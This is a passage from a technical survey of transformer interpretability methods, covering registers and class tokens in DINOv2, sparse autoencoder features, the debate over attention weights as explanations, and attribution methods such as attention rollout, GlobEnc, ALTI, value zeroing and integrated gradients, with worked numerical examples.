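Lappe and Giese tested this on DINOv2 models with registers in four sizes: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). They first measured how the class token divided its attention between patches and registers in the last layer. In the small and base models it attended mainly to patches, while in the large and giant models it gave registers much more weight. The split varied widely between images in the giant model, and for some images the class token gave patches almost no weight.

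A register could receive a large attention weight but contribute a very short vector, so attention weights alone do not measure how much it contributes to the output. The researchers therefore let the final class token attend only to patches, or only to registers, by setting the other attention weights to zero. They compared each result with the normal output using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images.

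The assumption holds for the small and base models, where the patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly. The match weakened as the models grew, and the assumption fails for the giant model, where the register-only output was closer to the normal one.

A classification test gave a similar result. Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on normal outputs, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and then applied it to patch-only and register-only outputs. It performed poorly on patch-only outputs from the two larger models, and Lappe and Giese conclude that the class information does not come from the patch features. The test shows that the patch-only output is a poor substitute for the full output, but it doesn't quite establish their conclusion, because the patch-only output might contain the same information in a form that this classifier was not trained to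 use.

A clean attention map can be misleading. For one image, the giant model's map had no bright spots in the background, but the patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the two outputs pointed in almost unrelated directions. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this large for every image.

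The sign of this number is informative too. If P is the patch part and R the register part, the similarity between P and the full output P + R is

(‖P‖² + P·R) / (‖P‖ ‖P + R‖)

This is negative only if P·R is less than −‖P‖², so the registers must have slightly more than cancelled the patches' contribution along the direction of P.

All the image information in the registers came from patches, since the registers start with none. They collected it in earlier layers, and the last layer's attention map cannot show which patches it came from.

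### Whether the stored information depends on the image

Earlier work had suggested that high-norm vectors are nearly the same for every image, which would make them useless for storing information about a particular image. Lappe and Giese found that the giant model's longest register also appeared nearly constant, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between its vectors for different images.

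A few very large entries can produce a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although their last two entries are different. In the giant model, the normalisation step before attention shrinks the largest entries, and the key and value matrices can filter them out. The smaller entries can then carry information that differs between images. This reconciles the high similarity with the earlier finding that high-norm vectors are good for classification.

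### The class token's own residual connection

The comparison between patches and registers leaves out the residual connection, which adds the class token's previous vector to the attention output.

The class token is present from the first layer, so it can gather information about the image long before the last layer. Lappe and Giese therefore describe it as a kind of register that tends strongly to preserve its own content.

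For the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers, the length of the patches' contribution in the last layer was compared with the length of the vector on the residual connection. Both parts mattered in the three smaller models. In the giant model, the residual connection dominated. Its class token was already very similar to its final form one layer earlier, so the last layer made only small corrections. Patch-only outputs again matched normal outputs poorly in the larger models.

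Removing registers alone would therefore not make the last attention map reliable. Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers, and using training penalties to keep patches from storing global information in their place. They did not train such a model, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

Even when the patch integration assumption holds, a patch vector may contain information from other parts of the image. DINOv2 base passed the test of this assumption, but sparse autoencoders reveal features in it that are active at patches away from the object they depend on.

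### Features that are active away from their evidence

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden vector as a small number of active features chosen from a large learned set. For a hidden vector h, a common version computes the feature activations z as

z = ReLU(W(h − b))

where W and b are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A second learned matrix then reconstructs h from z. During training, a penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero.

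To find out what a feature means, researchers usually look at the patches where it is most active. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used this approach to identify features such as one in CLIP that responds to Brazilian landmarks, flags and street patterns. The approach works well if the evidence for a feature lies at the patches where it is active, but in a transformer the evidence may lie anywhere in the image.

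Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2 base with four registers. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. When the researchers masked the animal, the feature disappeared. They call these "Elsewhere" features because each one indicates that the object is in the image but not at the patch where the feature is active. Such a feature depends on the rabbit, even though a map of it would suggest that the model recognises the rabbit by the grass around it.

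Fel and colleagues also found hundreds of features that were active only at the registers. The ones they examined represented properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. Only one feature was exclusive to the class token, and it was active for every image.

### Tracing a feature back to patches

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, developed a way to find the evidence for a feature directly. They choose one feature at one position and use an attribution method, mainly AttnLRP, to score how much each input patch contributes to the feature's activation there. AttnLRP passes relevance scores backwards through the network. The resulting map is an effective receptive field for one feature in one image, whereas Luo and colleagues averaged theirs over many images.

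Han and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer image model. One feature seemed to represent despair. They report that it is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. In their example image, the feature was most active at a patch of background floor that showed neither, but the attribution map pointed to the spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

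To test the maps, the researchers started with a blank image and inserted patches from the original one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The better the ranking, the faster this should restore the feature's activation. Across the layers, ranking patches by attribution restored it faster than ranking them by the feature's own activation. AttnLRP performed best of the four attribution methods, which included integrated gradients. Attribution helped slightly even for features that were active at the patches containing their evidence.

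To estimate how common displaced features are, Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer and marked those whose most active patches did not match their attribution maps. Such features were rare before layer 9, and all of those early ones were active only at the class token. The share rose sharply in later layers and peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22.

If the 100 features were a random sample, 14 matches would be compatible with a true share of about 9 to 22 percent. The researchers judged each case by eye and acknowledge that this is subjective. The count also relies on the attribution maps, so an error in a map could make a normal feature look displaced. Still, most of the features they inspected were active at or near their evidence even in layer 22, so looking at the most active patches remains a reasonable first step.

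The insertion test also has limits. It uses a mostly blank image, which is unlike anything in the model's training data. The test also shows only which patches are enough to restore a feature, not which ones the feature needs. If two parts of an image can each activate the feature on their own, inserting either will restore it, even though neither is necessary.

### From causal claims to attributional evidence

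The same research group later renamed the method from Causal Feature Explanation to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They say that the maps provide "attributional evidence" for a feature and that the framework does not claim formal causal identification. This description is more accurate, since an attribution map is a calculation about one forward pass and does not involve changing the image. They describe the insertion test as a proxy for whether the selected patches are sufficient.

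Kim and colleagues also use the term "instance-specific effective receptive field" for the map of one feature in one image. Such maps helped explain a feature in layer 22 whose most active patches seemed to have nothing in common. The maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The feature apparently represented the number three, which no single patch in the first two images could show.

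Directly changing a feature provides another kind of evidence. Stevens and colleagues suppressed features in the patch vectors and measured the effect on the model's output. When they removed features for materials such as sand or grass, the model stopped labelling those areas correctly, while its labels for the rest of the scene stayed the same. This shows what a feature does later in the network, but not which part of the image activated it.

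Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the changed vectors back into an image. Suppose a patch has the hidden vector h, and the feature has activation z and direction w. They compute

new h = h + (γ − 1) z w

where γ sets the new strength of the feature. A value of 0 removes it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. A separate network then decodes the patch vectors into a picture. For one bird feature, the most active examples left it unclear whether the feature represented pale tail feathers, the tail's pose or a bird in flight. In the reconstructions, increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which pointed to its colour.

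To measure the benefit, the researchers asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, to predict which of two new images would activate a feature more strongly. When they added reconstructions to examples of high and low activation, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons and fell by 0.7 points in the other. The test excluded features with more than 20 percent of their activation in the background, so it left out many of those that are hardest to interpret by location.

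The method can also trace class-token features, which have no natural place in the image. Gu and colleagues use gradients to find the patch features that most affect a given class-token feature. In one example, the top patch feature was an "Elsewhere" feature, so this step can lead to a background position. Finding the original evidence would then require tracing that patch feature back to the input as well.

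Changing individual patch features moved the measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time. The figure was 87.0 percent for class-token features, which the researchers changed through combinations of patch features. A reconstruction is therefore useful evidence about a feature's meaning, but it also reflects errors in the sparse autoencoder and the decoder.

### Summary positions in text

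Jiang and colleagues note that language models also form high-norm positions that attract a lot of attention. These positions only partly resemble those in image models, because most language models have a causal mask. With this mask, the first position, where attention sinks usually form, cannot hold a summary of the prompt.

A later position can store information from earlier tokens. In the sentence "The hotel was cheap, clean and close to the station.", the full stop can draw on every word before it. If a later position attends to the full stop, it may take in information about the hotel, although an attention map would show only a link to a punctuation mark. The position of a person's name can likewise store facts mentioned earlier in the text.

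DeLise and Cromelin's experiment with a limited cache shows that some language models store information about earlier text at later positions. These models could still identify a secret code after its position had left the cache, so the remaining keys and values must have contained information about the code, even though the words at those positions did not.

The experiment does not show which positions held the information. It may have been concentrated at a few summary positions or spread over many. The experiment also does not show that models rely on stored copies when the original text is still available. In the hybrid models that Qiao and colleagues studied, the full-attention layers seemed to fetch distant information directly, since performance dropped when those layers could no longer reach it.

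To separate these possibilities, a researcher could adapt Lappe and Giese's test by letting the final position attend only to the original words, or only to the suspected summary positions, and comparing the results with the normal output. Restricting attention in the last layer alone would not be enough, because the final position may already have collected the information in earlier layers. Han and colleagues propose extending their feature maps to language models. Such maps could show which words activate a feature at a punctuation mark or a name.

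## Combining attention maps and vector contributions across layers

After the first layer, attention weights apply to hidden vectors that already mix several tokens, but people often read the weights as links between words. Brunner and colleagues list more than a dozen papers that do this or add up the attention a position receives across layers, even though its vector may hold a different mixture in each layer. Several methods try to correct the error by tracking how tokens mix from layer to layer.

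### Attention to vectors and attention to words

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how much the two readings differ. They applied Hidden Token Attribution, the gradient method described earlier, to 1,800 short inputs. For each attention head in BERT, they calculated how sensitive its output was to the vectors entering the head and to the network's input tokens, then compared both sensitivities with the head's attention weights.

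For the vectors entering the head, the correlation was above 0.85 in 90 percent of heads. This is partly expected, since the value route and the score route both contain the attention weight as a factor. For the input tokens, the correlation fell below 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. An attention map is therefore a good description of what a head does with the vectors it receives, but in deep layers it is a poor guide to the input tokens those vectors came from.

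BERT's early heads mostly attend to earlier positions and its late heads to later ones. When Pascual and colleagues traced the heads back to input tokens, this imbalance nearly disappeared after layer 4. The vectors at later positions already contained information from earlier text, so heads attending to them drew on text from both sides of a word. The late attention maps alone could therefore mislead a reader about which text the top layers use.

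Other heads gave most of their attention to the separator, a marker between two sentences. Tracing these heads back to the input showed that they drew on words from all over the text, and Pascual and colleagues conclude that the separator stores general context. But the method's shares always add up to 1, even for a head that adds almost nothing to a vector, so they can't show how much these heads contribute in total.

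### Different weights with the same output

Even within one head, different attention weights can produce the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the sequence has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions.

Let A be the matrix of attention weights and T the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after multiplication by the output matrix. The head's output is AT. If a value vector has d entries, T has rank at most d, however many rows it has. With n positions and n greater than d, some rows are combinations of others, so there are nonzero changes Ã for which

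Ã T = 0, and therefore (A + Ã) T = A T

For an input of n tokens and value vectors with d entries, the changes to a position's attention weights that leave the output the same form a space of at least n − d dimensions. The new weights must also add up to 1, which removes at most one dimension. They must not be negative either, but softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change in any remaining direction keeps them positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so with 512 input tokens, a position's weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output.

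The earlier example with three tokens shows the effect. The values were 1, 0 and 4, and the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gave an output of 1.025. Weights of 0.265, 0.545 and 0.190 give the same output. The largest weight is now on the second token instead of the first, but this change has no effect on any later part of the network.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example it is 0.060, 0 and 0.241 for both sets of weights. The second token correctly gets zero, because its value is zero. But the third token ranks above the first, although the first contributed 0.665 of the output and the third 0.360. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that reproduces the output, and these weights are not the same as each token's contribution. They can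 also be negative and need not add up to 1.

In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as inputs get longer. Raw attention to the separator peaks in the middle layers, but effective attention does not. This is compatible with Pascual and colleagues' finding if the separator's vector holds general context but the heads copy little of it.

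The proof shows that nobody could work out the weights from the output, which is a reason not to read a weight as a contribution. The model still could not have computed different weights for the same input, because the queries and keys determine them exactly.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the same year, researchers were debating a related question about recurrent networks, an older architecture. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then average the resulting vectors with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

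Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with gradients, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. The average rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts by sport. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave nearly the same result. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 in both cases.

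Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its weights with trained parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen them freely for each text. Another possible explanation also doesn't show that the first is wrong.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by making the attention weights uniform. Accuracy on the two news tasks hardly changed, so shuffling the weights there could not show much about whether attention explains a model's outputs. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, however, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

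Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The resulting weights differed less from the original ones than the weights Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. To test whether the weights carried useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter inserted them into a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights also did better than the imitator's on two of the other three datasets, and about equally well on the last. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes attempts to train such imitators for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but these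 imitators did not learn to attend differently.

Trained attention weights therefore carry information about which words matter, but they do not reliably rank words by their effect. Another result from Jain and Wallace suggests why. They replaced the recurrent network before the attention layer with one that processes each word separately, so each vector the model attended to depended only on its own word. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on newsgroup posts. The simpler network differs in other ways, but the result fits the view that attention weights are a better guide to the effect of words when the vectors have not yet mixed information from different words.

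### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised two ways to trace attention in deep layers back to input tokens. Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies the maps together:

1. In each layer, average the attention maps of all heads to get one matrix A. (One can also learn how much each head should count.)
2. Combine it with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection: Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I.
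3. Start with R = I and go up through the layers, replacing R with ÂR each time.

Row i of the final R gives each token's share in the vector at position i. R is the path sum from the section on stacked layers, with attention weights and a fixed residual share in place of the real derivatives. Abnar and Zuidema justify the equal shares by writing a layer as V + AV = (I + A)V and dividing I + A by 2 so that each row sums to 1. But the omitted value matrices can make the attention output much shorter or longer than the vector on the residual connection.

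Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen output position, which a standard algorithm computes. A single path can carry as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity. Since the algorithm computes each token's score separately, the scores need not add up to 1.

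A model with two tokens and two layers shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the attention weights are:

| Layer | Attending position | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last map gives token 1 a share of only 0.10 in the final vector at position 2. But the vector that position 2 attends to most, its own, already took 0.6 of its content from token 1. Multiplying the two maps gives token 1 a share of

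0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62

With an equal residual share, position 2's weights become 0.3 and 0.7 in the first layer and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Position 1 gives itself 0.9 in the first layer, so rollout gives token 1

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last attention map | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product of the maps, no residual | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Rollout, half residual | 0.33 | 0.67 |
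| Rollout, four-fifths residual | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Flow, half residual | 0.35 | 0.75 |

If attention supplies a share m of each new vector and the residual connection supplies the rest, token 1's contribution is 0.7m − 0.08m², which is the larger one only if m is above about 0.78. So we can't tell from the attention maps alone which token contributed more.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the class token's attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The class token's attention in the first layer, where the vectors have not yet mixed, had a correlation of 0.69, so rollout hardly improved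 on it. On a sentiment model, they used gradients for comparison, and the correlation was 0.09 for the last layer's attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Flow also requires a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that, for d layers and n tokens, the number of steps grows with dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow. With 12 layers and 500 tokens, rollout takes 3 million steps and flow takes 9 trillion. In models with a causal mask, both methods favour the earliest tokens, which have the most paths to the output. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using either method on such models.

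Rollout is still used with its original assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it in this form to vision transformers and notes that the result does not depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map would be the same for either animal. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses terms such as "information flow" only for what rollout computes, not for how the hidden vectors change.

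### Measuring vectors instead of assuming shares

An attention weight is only one factor in what a head copies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore measures a token's contribution within a head by the length of the vector it supplies:

contribution of j to i = ‖A(i,j) WO value(j)‖

This corrects for tokens that receive a lot of attention but have very short value vectors, such as the start marker in the Gemma head described earlier.

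*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the calculation to BERT's residual connection and the normalisation that follows it. Normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector, so the result cannot be split exactly into parts. The paper therefore treats the standard deviation and attention weights from the actual run as constants. The output is then an exact sum of one vector per input position, plus a constant vector.

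This allowed them to measure how much of each new vector comes from other positions. They defined the mixing ratio as

‖sum of vectors from other positions‖ / (‖sum of vectors from other positions‖ + ‖vector from the same position‖)

On Wikipedia text, the average ratio was 18.8 percent in BERT and 16.2 percent in RoBERTa, a similar model. Rollout assumes equal shares, which implies ratios of 48.6 and 47.9 percent. A single corrected constant would also be inaccurate, because the ratio in BERT ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent across tokens and layers. The ratio was also higher in smaller models, at 37 percent in the smallest BERT and 15 percent in a large one.

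A mixing ratio of 19 percent seems to contradict the earlier finding that a position's own token accounts for only 31 percent of the sensitivity after one layer, but much of the difference may come from how the two measures add vectors. If 57 other tokens contribute vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, the sum of those vectors is only √57, or about 7.5, times as long as one of them, while their separate lengths add up to 57 times as much. With a mixing ratio of 19 percent, the own token's share is then 36 percent if the lengths are added separately, as in Hidden Token Attribution. That method also includes the score route and the feed-forward network, which the mixing ratio leaves out.

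A vector with a low mixing ratio can still hold a lot of context. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that the vector on the residual connection is already a mixture produced by earlier layers.

### GlobEnc and ALTI

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) replaced the attention weights in rollout with measured contributions. It took the vectors defined by Kobayashi and colleagues and added the residual connection and normalisation that follow the feed-forward network, but left out the network's own output, which does not split into parts. It then multiplied the matrices of vector lengths across layers.

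The GlobEnc paper compared the scores with the gradient of the correct class multiplied by the input vector, a common measure of importance. For a BERT model fine-tuned on sentiment, the average rank correlation was −0.24 for standard rollout and 0.77 for GlobEnc. Replacing attention weights with vector lengths, while keeping the equal residual share, raised the correlation from −0.24 to 0.48. Using the measured residual as well raised it to 0.73.

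Adding only the first normalisation then reduced the correlation to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. Both normalisations multiply a few entries of the vector by unusually large or small learned weights. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two sets of weights tend to offset each other, so including only one distorts the lengths. A more complete calculation may therefore not be more accurate if it still omits something that would have cancelled the part it adds.

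Length also ignores direction. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, use the same vectors but score each one by how close it comes to the output. Their method, ALTI, gives the vector t(j) from position j the score

max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − t(j)‖)

where y is the output of the attention step after normalisation, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute entries. ALTI scales each position's scores to add up to 1 and combines the layers by rollout, as GlobEnc does.

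For example, suppose two tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0) and (−1, 0), so the output is (2, 0). Scoring by vector length gives them 75 and 25 percent. ALTI gives the first token 100 percent and the second zero, because the second vector points away from the output. ALTI's scores better describe what the output resembles, but they hide the second token's effect on it.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability. This measure is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. On sentences labelled for sentiment, BERT's comprehensiveness was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with integrated gradients (covered in the next section) and 0.074 with rollout. ALTI also did best on the other datasets and models they tested. Its token scores were more consistent than those of gradient methods across ten versions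 of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. But like rollout, ALTI leaves out the final classifier, so it gives the same scores for every class.

### Zeroing one value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced value zeroing, which avoids splitting the feed-forward network. To measure how much position i depends on position j in one layer, the method sets value(j) to zero in every head and recalculates the layer's output. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original outputs at position i. The queries, keys and attention weights stay the same, and the residual connection, normalisations and feed-forward network run as usual. Rollout then combines the scores across layers.

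In each test sentence, a single word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" requires "do". When the verb was hidden, value zeroing gave the deciding word more weight than the other attention-based methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. A second test measured how much the model's answer changed when each input word was blanked out. The last column of the table shows how well each method's ranking matched these changes.

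| Method | Correlation with gradient × input (sentiment) | Comprehensiveness (sentiment) | Correlation with effect of blanking a word (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | −0.24 | 0.074 | −0.07 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.174 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | Not tested | Not tested | 0.31 |

All these figures are for fine-tuned BERT models, but each column comes from a different study. GlobEnc correlates strongly with gradients, yet its comprehensiveness is below the 0.204 that Ferrando and colleagues report for plain gradients, and its ranking is unrelated to the effect of blanking words. A high correlation with gradients is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also makes this criticism, noting that gradient methods often disagree with each other.

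The best result in the last column is only 0.31. One word settles the answer in these sentences, so the ranking of the other words may be mostly noise, which would lower the correlation for every method. But Ferrando and colleagues also tested verb agreement, where GlobEnc had a comprehensiveness of 0.251, compared with 0.108 for rollout and 0.372 for ALTI. How good a method looks depends heavily on the test, although ALTI did better than GlobEnc in both studies that compared them.

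### Splitting the final vector exactly

Rollout, GlobEnc, ALTI and value zeroing all reduce the link between two positions to a single number per layer. When a later head copies from a position, these methods treat it as copying each token's content in proportion to that token's share of the vector. Suppose 90 percent of a position's vector is content from its own token, A, stored in one set of entries, and 10 percent is content from another token, B, stored in another set. If the head's value matrix reads only the second set, the head copies nothing from A, but rollout still gives A 90 percent of the credit.

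Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoid this problem by tracking full vectors. They divide each hidden vector into one component for each input token, plus a remainder for the model's constant terms:

v(i,L) = Σ c(i,k,L) + b(i,L)

Here c(i,k,L) is the component from token k at position i after layer L, and b(i,L) is the remainder. At the start, each position contains only its own token's vector. The components then pass through each layer separately:

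- In a normalisation step, they all use the standard deviation of the complete vector.
- In an attention head, they all use the attention weights from the actual run.
- In the feed-forward network, a tangent line replaces the activation function at the value it actually received. Each component is multiplied by the line's slope, and the intercept goes into the remainder.

The components add up exactly to the model's final vector, and they divide the score of every possible next word among the input tokens. To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its contribution from these scores and calculate how much the log probability of the actual next word changes. This takes only one run of the model and works for several tokens at once.

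They tried the method on a version of Meta's language model OPT with about 125 million parameters. Its importance scores correlated only weakly with gradients and even more weakly with attention weights. Of the attention weights, those in the first layer matched best, as in the small model of Abnar and Zuidema. The strongest predictor of importance was how often two words occur together, as with "wedding" and "groom". When the next word was a personal pronoun, the most important earlier word referred to the same person only 27 percent of the time. Choosing the most recent pronoun was right 37 percent of the time.

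These experiments compare the scores with other measures and with linguistic expectations. None of them removes a word and runs the model again, so they don't test whether the scores are faithful.

### Why an exact sum can miss an effect

An output can be divided among tokens in more than one way that adds up exactly. Suppose an activation function squares its input, which is 3 because one token contributes 1 and another contributes 2. The output is 9. The tangent at 3 has slope 6 and intercept −9, so it assigns 6 to the first token and 12 to the second, with a remainder of −9. A straight line from zero has slope 3 and assigns them 3 and 6. Both divisions add up to 9, but neither gives the effect of removing a token, which is a drop of 5 for the first token and 8 for the second.

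Attention creates a larger gap in attribution. A head's output is always the sum of its weighted value vectors, however the weights were determined, so a decomposition can sum exactly to the output and still omit the input tokens' influence through the attention scores.

In the three-token example, subtracting the second token's contribution of 0 leaves the output at 1.025. But removing the token and recalculating the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.881 and 0.119, and the output to 1.358.

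In a language model, the score route can determine the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions a red car and a blue house, then asks for the colour of the house. A head may use the word "house" in the question to find "blue" and copy it. A decomposition with fixed weights would attribute the answer mainly to "blue", which correctly describes what the head copied. But replacing "house" with "car" in the question would change the answer to "red", and the decomposition does not show this dependence.

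Norm-based contributions, GlobEnc, ALTI and value zeroing also leave out the score route, since they all use the attention weights from the original run. Value zeroing does this deliberately. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that removing a token's whole vector is an unreliable way to measure mixing because it also changes the attention pattern. However, the paper's faithfulness test blanks out words in the input, which changes the pattern too. Some of the mismatch between value zeroing's scores and the test results may therefore come from changes in attention that the method excludes.

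## Tracing with gradients and relevance propagation

The gradient of the whole model includes the score route, which methods that hold attention weights fixed leave out. Backpropagation applies the chain rule to every operation, so a single backward pass adds up all the routes in the path sum.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let F be the number to explain, such as the logit of the predicted token, which is the token's score before the final softmax. Let x(t) be the starting vector of input token t. The plain gradient is

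g(t) = ∂F / ∂x(t)

The gradient of F with respect to x(t) measures how fast F changes when x(t) changes slightly. It has one entry for each entry of x(t), and its length can serve as the token's score.

Gradient times input multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

score(t) = Σ x(t,k) g(t,k)

The sum runs over the entries k. In a linear model, this score equals the drop in F when zeros replace the token's vector. In a nonlinear model, it is an estimate, because the slope can change between the input and zero.

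Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope along a straight line. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, such as a black image or a text made of zero vectors:

score(t) = Σ (x(t,k) − x′(t,k)) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(t,k) dα

The scores of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

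A function of one variable shows why the average can help:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If a function rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Gradient times input is therefore also zero, even though setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the change in x by the average slope along the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1. An attention head is similarly flat when it already gives one token nearly all its weight, so changing that token's attention score has little effect on the weights unless the score drops a lot.

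Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, suggest adding second derivatives, which can detect an effect where the first derivative is zero. Second derivatives do not help in this example because the function is constant around x = 2, so all its derivatives there are zero.

Integrated gradients has the opposite limitation. Its score of 1 correctly describes the difference between x = 2 and x = 0, but lowering x from 2 to 1.5 does not change the output. Integrated gradients is complete and also linear, meaning that its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that a method with both properties can still predict a model's behaviour near the input no better than random guessing.

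### Baselines and paths

In the same example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score from 1 to 0, since f(1) and f(2) are equal. Each score is correct for its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself.

The attribution also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is always the smaller input along the straight line. Changing one input at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, Sarpong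 and Commey point out that every proof of this kind fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

In language models, the straight line from zero vectors to the actual input passes through inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients along this line in Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta language model. In their example, the word "Columbia" led the model to predict that a person was liberal. Near the zero vectors, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, which act as attention sinks. Halfway along, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The gradient at the actual input picked out "Columbia", but the score integrated along the line obscured it.

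Normalisation may partly explain the large gradients. Llama normalises each vector before attention, so shrinking a starting vector to 1 percent of its length barely changes the normalised vector, but a small change of fixed size to the shrunken vector moves the normalised vector about 100 times as far. These large gradients are at right angles to the starting vector, so the products of their entries with the vector's entries cancel when summed. Liu and colleagues instead take the length of the vector of products, which prevents the cancellation, but the scores then no longer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

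### Relevance propagation

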